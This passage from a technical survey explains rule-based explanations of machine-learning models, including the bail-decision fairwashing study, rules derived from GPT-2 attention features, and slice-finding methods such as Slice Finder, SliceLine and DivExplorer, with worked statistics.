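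Their alternative is the confident itemset, a set of conditions that strongly predicts one of the model's labels, however rare the set is. The program starts with single conditions and keeps those whose confidence for a label reaches a threshold, such as 0.7. It then builds longer sets as Apriori does, but requires every smaller set within them to pass the confidence threshold instead of a support threshold. The published formula for confidence is a lift, though the values in the paper's examples never exceed 1 and behave like precision. To predict the model's label for a new text, the program adds up the confidences of the matching itemsets for each label and picks the label with the highest total.

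Moradi and Samwald compared the methods on neural networks that classified three kinds of text. The figures are fidelities.

| Text | MUSE | LIME | Confident itemsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, by topic | 75.4% | 85.9% | 92.5% |
| Phrases from film reviews, by sentiment | 72.2% | 84.0% | 89.1% |
| Text messages, spam or not | 73.1% | 83.2% | 91.0% |

On text, MUSE was only about one point better than choosing the most important words for each label. It did much better on three tables of data, where its fidelity was 81% to 88%, compared with 87% to 92% for confident itemsets. Twenty researchers and postgraduate students also rated how easy the explanations were to understand and use. On text, they gave MUSE an average of 1.24 out of 5 and confident itemsets 3.33.

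The comparison probably understates what MUSE can do. Moradi and Samwald wrote their own version of it for text and used it to explain single predictions, though MUSE is meant to summarise a whole model. Dropping the support requirement can also let in itemsets backed by very few examples. One of Moradi and Samwald's itemsets links the word "ribavirin" to the topic "substance" with a confidence of 1.0, but the word occurs in only 2.9% of the questions with that label. That is one question in 34, so the confidence may rest on a single question.

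### The bail-decision study

Rules with a fidelity near 100% may still use different features from the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether such rules could lead people to trust a model they would otherwise reject. Their data covered about 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail, with 37 features for each. The model's task was to label a defendant "risky" if they were likely to flee or commit another crime.

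Lakkaraju and Bastani first showed the features to 47 law students and asked which a bail model should use and which it should leave out. The students clearly favoured leaving out race and gender, and they most wanted the model to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two. For example, it labelled African American men who did not pay rent as risky. The model was a two-level rule set, so the researchers could show it to people directly. It classified 83.28% of the defendants in the test data correctly.

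They next used a modified MUSE to produce three summaries of this model. They kept a feature out by removing every candidate that mentioned it, and brought one in by adding a reward for including it. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one summary, along with its fidelity and a warning that the rules showed correlations, not causes. The students then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

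| Students saw | Race and gender | Jail and failure to appear | Fidelity | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The summaries had almost the same fidelity, and the students least trusted the one with the highest fidelity. Their trust depended on whether they saw race and gender in the rules, as their written reasons confirm.

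Each group had only around ten students. The 9.1% is one student in 11, and 88% is closest to seven in eight. With those counts, the 95% Wilson intervals are 2% to 38% for the model and 53% to 98% for the summary with the features students wanted. These don't overlap, so the main effect is unlikely to be chance. The difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, so there is little evidence that adding the wanted features raised trust further. Lakkaraju and Bastani's headline figure, that students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing the misleading summary, would have halved if one more student had trusted the model itself.

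### How a faithful summary can hide a feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved that a summary with perfect fidelity can mislead. Suppose each person has two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal. People consider x₁ harmless but object to the use of x₂. The model outputs 1 if x₂ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, while the summary applies the same rule to x₁. Because x₁ = x₂, the two agree on every person and fidelity is 100%. But the summary mentions only x₁, so it hides the model's use of x₂.

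Real features are rarely identical, so a second theorem covers approximate cases. Suppose the best unrestricted summary disagrees with the model on 1% of people, and a substitute model without the objectionable features also disagrees with the original on 1%. Suppose leaving those features out of a summary of the substitute raises that summary's disagreement with the substitute by 0.5 percentage points. The theorem's bound is the sum of these figures, with the substitute's disagreement counted twice: 1% + 2 × 1% + 0.5% = 3.5%. A summary that omits the objectionable features and has a fidelity of at least 96.5% is therefore guaranteed to exist. The better the other features can stand in for race, the easier it is to hide a model's use of race.

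In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) produced misleading rules with a different method. They searched for decision lists that imitate an unfair model but look fairer, measuring unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. For a model that predicted income, the gap between men and women was 0.13, and they found a list with a gap of 0.058 and a fidelity of 90.8%. For a model that predicted repeat offending, the gap between racial groups was 0.17, and they found a list with a gap of 0.080, but its fidelity was only 74.8%. An auditor who required 90% fidelity would have accepted the first list and rejected the second.

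Limiting the length of rules makes them readable, but it can also help to hide discrimination. A regulator might require a company to explain its model with a small decision tree that shows only the most important decisions. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) proves for a simple setting that the company could then discriminate openly in its model without the tree showing any sign of it.

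### Ways to expose a hidden feature

A summary can be tested on people for whom the features are related differently. If x₁ and x₂ became independent and each was positive half the time, the summary in the proof would agree with the model on only half of all people. In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) built MUSE summaries from one state's bail data and tested them on another state's defendants. Fidelity fell from 75% to 59%. They also designed a search that minimises the worst disagreement after small shifts in a few features. Fidelity fell only from 82% to 77% for a group of rule sets found this way, each for a different cluster of defendants. For a single rule set found this way, fidelity started lower but was also stable, falling from 64% to 61%.

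An auditor can also compare fidelity between groups of people. A fidelity of 98.2% means the summary is wrong in 1.8% of cases. If all of those cases were in a group making up a tenth of the population, fidelity in that group would be only 82%. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes large gaps as a possible sign of manipulation. But every imperfect summary has some gaps, and there would be none in the proof's example. No known check can rule out manipulation. New data may not expose a manipulated summary either. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such summaries can also work for people outside the group they were built to explain.

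Lakkaraju and Bastani respond by letting readers ask questions. A judge could ask MUSE how the model treats defendants of different races, and the program would use race in the outer rules. The researchers gave this option to the six law students who had not taken part in the main experiment, and only one trusted the model.

Only one of the six people trusted the model, which would be surprising if the option made no difference and readers still trusted it 88% of the time. This suggests that the option helps, but six people are too few to show how much. The 95% interval for one in six runs from 3% to 56%, so more than half of such readers might still trust the model. These students also had reason to ask about race and gender, because they had already been asked which features a bail model should leave out. A company that wanted to hide its use of race could refuse to offer race as an option.

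Rules arranged by race can show that a model labels more defendants of one race as risky, but not whether the model uses race itself. A model that ignored race could produce the same pattern by using something correlated with it, such as a postcode. To tell the difference, an auditor would have to change a defendant's recorded race, keep everything else the same and run the model again.

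## Rules over tokens for features inside GPT-2

The bail study showed that a rule set can match a model's outputs almost perfectly and still use different information from the model. One way to reduce this risk is to derive the rules from the model's weights. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) does this for GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The if-part of each rule is a condition on the words in a text, and the then-part is that a certain feature inside the model is active.

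### Tokens, attention heads and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information between tokens. At each token, it gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, then outputs a weighted sum of information from them. In "Most people in Vancouver speak", a head at "speak" might give most of the weight to "Vancouver", which would help the model continue with "English".

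The individual numbers in a head's output are hard to interpret, so researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the output as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. A feature's activation is the amount of it in the sum, which is zero for most features on any given token.

To learn what a feature responds to, researchers usually read the texts that activate it most, or ask a language model to summarise them. Friedman and colleagues consider this method subjective and often incomplete. If the texts for one feature mention Canada, several cities and some languages, it is unclear which of these matters. The texts also don't show which words would have switched the feature off. Liu and Deng (2026) add in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that a summary of these texts cannot specify how suppressing the feature would change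 the model's computation.

### Two scores from the model's weights

Let x_t be the vector of the current token and x_i the vector of an earlier one. An attention head has three matrices of weights, W_Q, W_K and W_V. It compares the two tokens by calculating

s_i = (W_Q x_t) · (W_K x_i).

The current token's attention weight on token i, a_i, is proportional to exp(s_i), and the weights sum to 1. The head's output is y = Σ a_i W_V x_i. The activation of an output feature with direction u is y · u, or zero if y · u is negative.

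The next step is to replace each vector with its own features. A sparse autoencoder for the head's input gives x_i as approximately the sum of f_k(x_i) d_k, where f_k(x_i) is the activation of feature k and d_k is its direction. Both formulas then break up into small terms:

s_i = Σ f_q(x_t) f_k(x_i) × attention score(q, k), where attention score(q, k) = (W_Q d_q) · (W_K d_k)

y · u = Σ a_i f_k(x_i) × value score(k), where value score(k) = (W_V d_k) · u.

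Here q, the query feature, is a feature of the current token, and k, the key feature, is a feature of an earlier token. The attention score measures how strongly a token with feature q attends to a token with feature k. The value score measures how much feature k then raises or lowers the output feature. Both scores depend only on the weights of the model and the autoencoders, so calculating them requires no example texts.

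In the first layer, each input vector stands for one token at one position, so a pair of input features translates directly into a pair of words. The output feature has no such translation. Friedman and colleagues illustrate their rules with arrows pointing to words such as "English", but the rules they tested predict only whether a numbered feature is active.

### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

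A pair with two positive scores gives a skip-gram rule, which has the form "if an earlier token is A and the current token is B, the feature is active". Any number of words can come between A and B. For example, one feature in GPT-2's first layer is active at "then" in sentences such as "If that's his attitude, then". A single skip-gram rule, "If" followed by "then", explains most of this feature's behaviour.

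The table shows the highest-scoring pairs for three first-layer features, along with one pair that suppresses the third.

| Feature active in | Earlier token | Value score | Current token | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If … then" sentences | If | 0.139 | then | 0.132 |
| Texts about cars | vehicle | 0.145 | sober | 0.141 |
| Ends of web addresses | :// | 0.119 | com | 0.079 |
| Ends of web addresses (suppressed) | twitter | −0.007 | com | 0.097 |

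The last row gives an absence rule: if "twitter" comes before "com", the feature for web addresses tends not to be active. The value score of "twitter" is barely below zero, so it must suppress the feature mainly by taking attention away from other tokens. If "com" could attend only to "://" and "twitter" and divided its attention equally, the attention-weighted sum of the value scores would fall from 0.119 with "://" alone to (0.119 − 0.007) / 2 = 0.056, roughly halving the activation.

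When some tokens raise a feature's activation and others lower it, the outcome can depend on how many there are of each. A rule that describes this is a counting rule. Suppose Toronto and Vancouver each have a value score of 1 for an "English" feature, Montreal has −1, and "speak" attends equally to every city. After "People in Toronto, Vancouver and Montreal speak", the sum is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3, which is positive, so the feature is active. With one mention of Toronto and two of Montreal, the sum is negative and the feature is inactive.

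A head can also count how often a single word occurs if another token, such as the one at the start of the text, always receives some attention. If that token receives as much attention as one occurrence of "games", "games" receives half of the attention when it occurs once and three quarters when it occurs three times. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature whose activation tends to be higher when "games" occurs several times. They isolated only a few counting rules, so it is unclear how common such rules are.

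### Choosing among 600 million pairs

The autoencoder for the input has 24,576 features, so each output feature has about 604 million possible pairs. The program picks the 100 key features with the highest value scores. For each of these, it picks the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. This leaves 10,000 pairs, which it ranks in one of two ways.

Ranking by weight sorts pairs of words by the product of their attention score and value score. This product doesn't depend on how often the two words occur together, so a pair such as "vehicle" and "sober" can rank first even if few texts contain both.

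Ranking by gradient uses a small set of training texts. The program multiplies each pair's attention score by a number m, which starts at 1, and calculates how quickly the output feature's activation changes as m changes. The pair's importance is the average of this rate over the texts. A pair that never occurs in the texts has zero importance, even if its scores are large.

The top pairs from either ranking form a list of rules. The list predicts that the feature is active if at least one rule's conditions hold.

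### How well the lists predict activation

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and sampled 100 features per head. For each feature, they collected the texts that activated it most and an equal number of random texts that did not activate it. The paper's main text reports 100 of each kind, split into two sets, while the appendix reports 150, split into three. Either way, this left about 50 active and 50 inactive examples for each feature's final test.

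They measured precision and recall. Recall is the share of active examples that the list matches, so it corresponds to the error share of an error rule. Adding a rule to a list joined by "or" never removes a match, so recall cannot fall, but precision can, because the new rule may also match inactive examples. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

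Average results improved as the lists grew from about ten pairs towards a thousand. Ranking by gradient gave higher recall with fewer pairs, but lower precision. Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. Some features need this many because they respond to a topic. The feature for cars is active in texts about a vehicle veering off a highway, a new sports sedan and Tesla's Autopilot, which a single pair of words is unlikely to cover.

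The word "well" is imprecise, because the results are averages and the paper sets no F1 score that a feature must reach. The baseline is also high, because half of the test examples were active. A list that matched every example would have 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 score of 0.67. The paper doesn't compare the lists with ordinary descriptions based on example texts, so the test can't show which predicts activation better.

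### Why later layers do worse

Features in later layers had lower F1 scores and needed more rules. In those layers, a token's vector also contains information that earlier layers have moved there from other tokens. A complete rule over words would need more conditions, such as "A, then B, then C". It would also have to account for the layers between the attention heads, which the method ignores. Friedman and colleagues also suggest that the autoencoder's features may be poor building blocks for such rules.

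An example from a larger model shows how this misleads someone who looks only at words. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head at "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", attended strongly to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia onto "a", and the later head was responding to a country that didn't fit the rest of the text. A rule over tokens would show only a meaningless pairing of "a" with "Ivory". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

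Liu and Deng found a related pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They checked whether the input side of each feature aligned with a coherent group of tokens, such as variants of one word. Many features in the first layers did, but almost none did after the first third of the model. In two Gemma-2 models from Google, however, the share of such features was high in early layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. Both Gemma models use the same vectors to represent words at the input and output, so a late feature that predicts a word can also appear to respond to it.

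### Easy negatives and silent lists

The GPT-2 test makes the lists look more precise than they would be on ordinary text, because the inactive examples were random and few of them resembled the active ones. For the "If … then" feature, a random sample will rarely include hard examples, such as a text that contains both words but leaves the feature inactive. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this design favours recall over precision.

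Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive examples has a similar effect. A list that catches 80% of active examples and wrongly matches 5% of inactive ones would have a precision of 0.80 / 0.85, or 94%, in a balanced test. If the feature is active on 1% of the tokens in ordinary text, the same list would have a precision of about 14% there, because inactive tokens are 99 times as common as active ones.

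*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* deals with the first problem but not the second.

 

This 2026 paper describes groups of tokens with rules of at most 20 words. Claude Haiku 5.5 writes each rule after seeing 30 tokens inside the group and 30 outside it. The outside tokens match the inside ones in length and frequency, so a rule cannot succeed by picking out short common words, for example. But the test again uses fixed numbers of inside and outside tokens instead of their true proportions, which favours broad rules.

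The active examples in the GPT-2 test were also unusual because they had the highest activations. A feature may be strongly active after "If … then" and weakly active in many other contexts, and the test would miss all the weaker activations. The test also recorded only whether a feature was active, so it could not detect a word that halves an activation.

Average precision is also inflated because a list that matched nothing in the test received a precision of 100%. If four lists in ten match nothing and the other six have a precision of 70%, the average is 82%. Short lists are the most likely to match nothing, so this inflates precision most when there are few rules. It may also partly explain why ranking by weight has higher precision, since that method can select pairs that hardly ever occur. The F1 scores don't have this problem, because a list that matches nothing has a recall of zero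 and therefore an F1 score of zero.

### How common absence rules are

To look for absence rules, Friedman and colleagues took the highest-scoring pair for each output feature and searched for a distractor. A distractor is another key feature that receives more attention from the same query feature but has a negative value score, as "twitter" does.

The paper gives three figures for how many features have one. The abstract puts the share at over a fourth in the first layer, the introduction at over a third, and the results section at a majority. The appendix breaks the share down by layer and describes it as growing in higher layers, which supports a majority across the whole model and a smaller share in the first layer. Its text gives no first-layer number, so it doesn't settle whether a fourth or a third is closer, though a share above a third would make both statements true.

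All three figures are rough estimates. The search counts a value score of −0.007 the same as a much lower one, so the figures may include distractors with little effect. It also examines only one pair per feature, so it can miss distractors for the other pairs.

In tests on texts, between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and these examples had lower activations on average. For first-layer features, the researchers also added the distractor to the start of matching texts, from one to four times, and activation fell further with each copy. This is stronger evidence that distractors lower activation than the comparison of existing texts, because the added word was the only difference.

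### Whether 100 rules are readable

A list of 100 skip-gram rules has 200 conditions, but each rule has only two and the rules don't interact, which makes the list easier to read. Many rules also share words. If ten earlier words each pair with the same ten current words, a reader can read all 100 rules as two lists of ten words. The feature for cars partly has this form, since "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" all pair with "sober". But the program doesn't group rules this way, and Friedman and colleagues didn't test whether people could use the lists.

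*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small language for describing features in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. A description can match an exact string, any form of a word, or any member of a category such as colours, and it can limit the match to a context such as politics. One category for vehicles could replace dozens of skip-gram rules. The median description had 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for two methods that use ordinary English, and the descriptions were about as accurate.

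The shorter form has two drawbacks. First, someone has to judge whether a word belongs to a category. Boggust and colleagues used a language model for this, whereas a simple text search can check a skip-gram rule in the first layer. Second, their descriptions come from the ten texts with the highest activations. If the word "twitter" suppresses the feature, those texts are unlikely to contain it, so the description would probably leave out the exception.

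### Rules and programs for larger models

Research on larger models has mostly described where attention heads attend, rather than listing rules for each output feature. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains the attention in a particular text through pairs of features, much as the attention score does. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the interactions between query and key vectors into a few interpretable components.

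Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, went beyond pairs of words and described heads with short Python programs. They showed a language model a summary of a head's attention on example sentences and asked it to write a program that predicts the attention from the text alone. With the best program for each head, the average overlap between real and predicted attention was 79% for Llama-3B, where 100% means the two are identical. For GPT-2 it was 69% according to the main text and 61% according to an appendix.

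Replacing a head's attention calculation with a program also tests whether the program captures what matters for the model's predictions. Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of the heads in each of three models, starting with those the programs matched best. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. But in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, removing the same heads entirely did about as little harm. Many of the best-matched heads attend mainly to the first token and contribute little, so matching them closely explains little of the model's behaviour.

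Even a rule that fits every example a researcher has seen can have exceptions. Luger and colleagues found an attention head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. The pairs of features behind individual examples suggested a simple rule for all years from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tested successive years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

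## Searching tables of people for subsets with high error

In a table of people, each column is a readable property, such as age or education, so a program can use the columns directly as conditions. It is harder to weigh how badly a model does on a subset, or slice, against how many people the slice contains. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduces Slice Finder, a program built to do this.

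Their main example is a model that uses US census records of about 30,000 people to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured the model's log loss instead of counting its errors. For one person, log loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. It is 0 for a correct answer given with certainty, 0.69 for a fifty-fifty guess and much higher for a confident mistake.

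| Slice | Average loss | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.35 | 30,000 | – |
| Men | 0.41 | 20,000 | 0.28 |
| Women | 0.22 | 10,000 | −0.29 |
| Professional occupations | 0.45 | 4,000 | 0.18 |
| Bachelor's degree | 0.44 | 5,000 | 0.17 |
| Master's degree | 0.49 | 1,600 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 0.56 | 400 | 0.33 |

People with doctorates have the highest average loss, but they account for only about 2% of the total loss. Even if the model had no loss on them, the overall average would fall only from 0.35 to 0.34. Men account for nearly 80% of the total loss, but they are also two thirds of the people, so the rule "if the person is a man" hardly narrows down where the loss is concentrated. Ranking by average loss favours tiny slices, while ranking by total loss favours slices that contain almost everyone.

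### Effect size and significance

The effect size in the last column compares the people in a slice, S, with everyone outside it, R:

φ = √2 × (average loss in S − average loss in R) / √(σ_S² + σ_R²).

Here σ_S² and σ_R² are the variances of the individual losses in the two groups. An effect size of 1 means the averages are about one standard deviation apart. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

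Professionals have a higher loss than men but a smaller effect size because the effect size compares each slice with the people outside it. The people outside the slice of men are women, and the model does unusually well on them, so the gap in average loss is 0.19. People outside the professional occupations have an average loss of about 0.33, so the gap is only 0.12.

Effect size doesn't depend on the number of people, so a slice of five can have a large one by luck. Slice Finder therefore also runs Welch's t-test, which divides the same gap by its uncertainty:

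t = (average loss in S − average loss in R) / √(σ_S²/|S| + σ_R²/|R|),

where |S| and |R| are the numbers of people. If losses vary equally inside and outside the slice, t is about 23 for men and 6.6 for people with doctorates. In large samples, a test at the 5% level requires only about 1.6, so both gaps are very unlikely to be chance. But men would still pass with an effect size of 0.03, which is too small to matter. Slice Finder therefore requires a slice to pass the t-test and to reach a minimum effect size that the user chooses.

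### How Slice Finder searches

When many slices meet both requirements, Slice Finder first lists those whose rules have the fewest conditions. It orders rules of equal length by slice size and then by effect size, with the largest first in both cases. Chung and colleagues considered ranking slices by a weighted sum of size and loss, but rejected this because users would struggle to set the weight, which determines how much extra loss makes up for a smaller slice.

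The main search method, lattice search, works as follows:

1. The program calculates the effect size of every slice with one condition.
2. It sorts those above the minimum in the order just described and runs the t-test on each.
3. It reports the slices that pass.
4. It adds one more condition to each slice that failed either requirement, leaving out any new slice that lies inside one it has already reported.
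5. It repeats these steps until it has as many slices as the user asked for or has none left to try.

The first five slices for the census model were married people (14,065 people, effect size 0.58), husbands (12,463, 0.52), wives (1,406, 0.46), people with a capital gain of exactly $3,103 (94, 0.87) and people with a capital gain of exactly $4,386 (67, 0.94). The slices with the largest effects come last because the program ranks by number of people before effect size. The first three slices contain largely the same people, because the program removes rules with unnecessary conditions but allows different rules to overlap.

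Chung and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data in two to separate the model's errors from its correct answers. The tree found married people first as well. A tree's slices can't overlap, so the others could contain only unmarried people. The next four slices each took at least four conditions to describe and contained 7, 855, 5 and 101 people.

To compare the methods, the researchers planted errors by flipping the correct answer for half the people in randomly chosen slices. Lattice search recovered the planted slices more accurately than the tree. Both did much better than a program that grouped similar people, which often found groups with no higher loss than the rest of the data.

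### False alarms from many tests

A test at the 5% level wrongly flags one harmless slice in 20, so false alarms become more likely as a program tests more slices. This is called the multiple-testing problem. If a program runs eight independent tests on harmless slices, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. A search through hundreds of slices is almost certain to produce false alarms.

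The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, each slice would have to pass at the 0.005% level, and the program would miss many real problems. The correction also requires the total number of tests in advance, which is impossible to provide if the user can extend the search at any time.

Slice Finder uses α-investing instead. This method starts with a budget for false alarms, such as 5%, and spends some or all of it on each test. The budget grows only when a slice passes. Slice Finder stakes its whole budget on each test, which works best if the real problems come early. Its search therefore helps by putting large slices with large effects first, since they are the most likely to pass.

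This procedure keeps the expected number of false discoveries at or below 5% of the expected number of all discoveries. This limit applies on average over many searches, and the procedure can't identify which reported slices are false.

Chung and colleagues tested this procedure separately. In most of their experiments, including the one that produced the lists above, they assumed that every slice was significant. The tree's slice of seven people had an effect size of 0.58. If losses varied equally inside and outside the slice, t would be about 1.5. A slice that small needs a t of about 1.9 to be significant, so a proper test would probably have removed it.

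*AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) adapts the search to Google's datasets, which can be too large for one computer. It resamples the data 20 times to estimate how much a slice's score varies by chance. Resampling also works for measures that aren't averages over individual examples. To save time, the program adds conditions first to the slices that came closest to significance.

On census data, an exhaustive search for rules with up to three conditions tested 63,861 slices and found 303 significant ones. The faster search tested 30,308 slices, found 374 significant ones and used an eighth of the computing time. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences in the number found to the randomness of resampling. They counted any slice with a p-value below 0.01 as significant, and with that threshold, tens of thousands of tests on harmless slices would produce hundreds of false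 positives. Many of the slices in both lists could therefore be chance findings.

### One score for size and error

Slice Finder's rule against reporting a slice within a slice can hide severe problems. Once it has reported married people, it never examines a smaller group of married people on whom the model might do far worse. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, raise this objection and return to the kind of weighted score that Chung and colleagues had rejected. With N for the size of the dataset and n for a slice's support, their score is

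score = α(lift − 1) − (1 − α)(N/n − 1).

The first part raises the score of slices with a high error rate, and the second lowers the score of small slices. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to α-investing. The whole dataset scores 0, and the program, SliceLine, reports only slices that score higher.

The "how many" rules from the invented example show how much the weight matters. Rule A matches 100 of 1,000 questions with a lift of 3, and Rule B matches 20 with a lift of 5.83.

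| | Lift − 1 | N/n − 1 | Score at α = 0.95 | Score at α = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 2 | 9 | 1.45 | 0.90 |
| Rule B | 4.83 | 49 | 2.14 | −0.55 |

Rule B scores higher at a weight of 0.95, the value Sagadeeva and Boehm used in most of their experiments. At 0.90, Rule A scores higher, and SliceLine wouldn't report Rule B at all. The two rules tie at about 0.934. The top slice also shrank as the weight rose in the experiments on real data.

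By default, SliceLine also requires a support of at least 32 or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. This would exclude Rule B at any weight. The experiments used 1% alone, which would allow it.

Sagadeeva and Boehm describe α = 0.5 as the balanced setting, at which halving a slice's size and doubling its error rate leaves the score unchanged. This is true only if the slice's score is 0. At α = 0.5 the score is half of (lift − N/n). Lift is the error share times N/n, and the error share can't exceed 1, so no slice can have a positive score and SliceLine would report nothing. Yet 0.5 is the default in their published algorithm. Rule A's score is positive only when α is above 0.82. Chung and colleagues therefore seem right to worry that such a weight is hard to set.

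### How pruning makes the search exact

A slice with a low error rate may contain one with a much higher error rate, so SliceLine uses the current slice's support and number of errors to calculate the highest score that any slice inside it could reach.

Suppose that in the invented data a condition matches 200 questions, the model gets 8 of them wrong, and the minimum support is 10. The best possible slice within these 200 has 10 questions, including all 8 errors. Its lift would be 6.67, and its score at α = 0.95 would be 0.95 × 5.67 − 0.05 × 99, or about 0.43. If the user wants only the top slice and the program has already found Rule A, which scores 1.45, it can skip every rule that includes this condition. A longer rule contains several shorter rules, each of which gives an upper limit on the longer rule's score, and the program uses the lowest of these limits.

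SliceLine skips only slices that could not have made the final list, so its search is exact for the chosen weight, minimum support and maximum number of conditions. On several datasets, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to cap rules at three or four conditions because too many slices had enough support. With a cap of three, SliceLine took 5.6 seconds on the census data. Slice Finder had taken more than 100 seconds, though on different hardware. The largest test used 192 million online advertising records and about 76 million possible conditions. Only 209 of these had enough support, and the search took under 45 minutes on a cluster of computers.

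SliceLine has no significance test. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely because the minimum support is large and a person checks the results. Their argument is plausible for the census data, where 1% is more than 300 people, but less so for a dataset of 1,000 examples, where the default minimum is 32.

### Every subgroup above a minimum size

A program can also measure every slice above a minimum size, so that it doesn't have to choose a score during the search. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) does this with fast methods for finding frequent combinations, which came from research on shopping baskets. For each slice, the program calculates the divergence, which is the rate of some outcome in the slice minus the rate in the whole dataset. Even with 100,000 slices above the minimum size, this takes about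 a dozen seconds. The article extends the same researchers' earlier method, DivExplorer, to rankings.

They applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime within two years. A false positive is a defendant who is scored as high-risk but doesn't reoffend, and a false negative is one who reoffends despite a low score.

| Subgroup | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
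|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9% | 70% |
| Under 25, more than three prior offences, male | 68% | 36% |
| Over 45, charged with a misdemeanour, Caucasian | 1% | 100% |

Among the young men with prior offences, the score gave a wrong high-risk label to 68% of those who did not reoffend, a divergence of 59.4 points. But it missed fewer of those who did reoffend than in the dataset as a whole. These two differences would partly cancel in a search that used the overall error rate, which might rank the subgroup much lower.

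The 68% is also less certain than would be expected from the subgroup's size, because a false-positive rate counts only people who did not reoffend. The minimum support was 1.75%, or about 100 people, but the published t-value of 6.1 implies a standard error of about 9.7 points for the divergence, which corresponds to only about 23 people who did not reoffend. The 95% Wilson interval for 68% of 23 people runs from about 48% to 83%, so the true rate is almost certainly far above 9%.

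### How much each condition contributes

Pastor and colleagues divide a subgroup's divergence among its conditions using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. A condition's contribution is the average change in divergence when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the conditions one at a time.

Suppose two conditions alone have divergences of 10 and 20 points, and together they have a divergence of 50. The first condition adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 20. The second adds 20 or 40, so its contribution is 30. The contributions always add up to the total divergence, here 50.

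For a set of conditions I, the contribution of condition c is

Σ |J|! (|I| − |J| − 1)! / |I|! × [Δ(J with c) − Δ(J)],

where Δ is the divergence and the sum runs over every set J of the other conditions, including the empty set. For the condition "male" in the COMPAS subgroup, this gives

⅓ Δ(male) + ⅙ [Δ(young, male) − Δ(young)] + ⅙ [Δ(priors, male) − Δ(priors)] + ⅓ [Δ(young, priors, male) − Δ(young, priors)].

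The divergence is 59.4 points with all three conditions and 52.7 points without "male", so the last term is 6.7 / 3, or about 2.2 points. After adding the other terms, Pastor and colleagues found that "male" accounts for only a small part of the 59.4 points. The other two conditions, being under 25 and having more than three prior offences, contribute similar amounts. Dropping "male" would therefore shorten the rule and lower the divergence only slightly.

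The three subgroups with the highest false-negative rates also need careful interpretation. All consist of people over 45 charged with a misdemeanour. The third condition is Caucasian in one, no prior offences in another and one to three prior offences in the last. All three have the same divergence, 30.2 points, because in each subgroup the score missed everyone who reoffended. The appearance of race in the top rule is therefore weak evidence that race matters there.

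### Letting the user change the ranking

A complete list of subgroups can be too long to read, and different users want different things from it. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) describes a tool that lets users reorder the list as they work. The tool picks 100 random rows from a table and uses a beam search, like the one for anchors, to find rules that match each row. The rules have at most three conditions, and the search keeps the 50 best rules at each step for each measure of interest.

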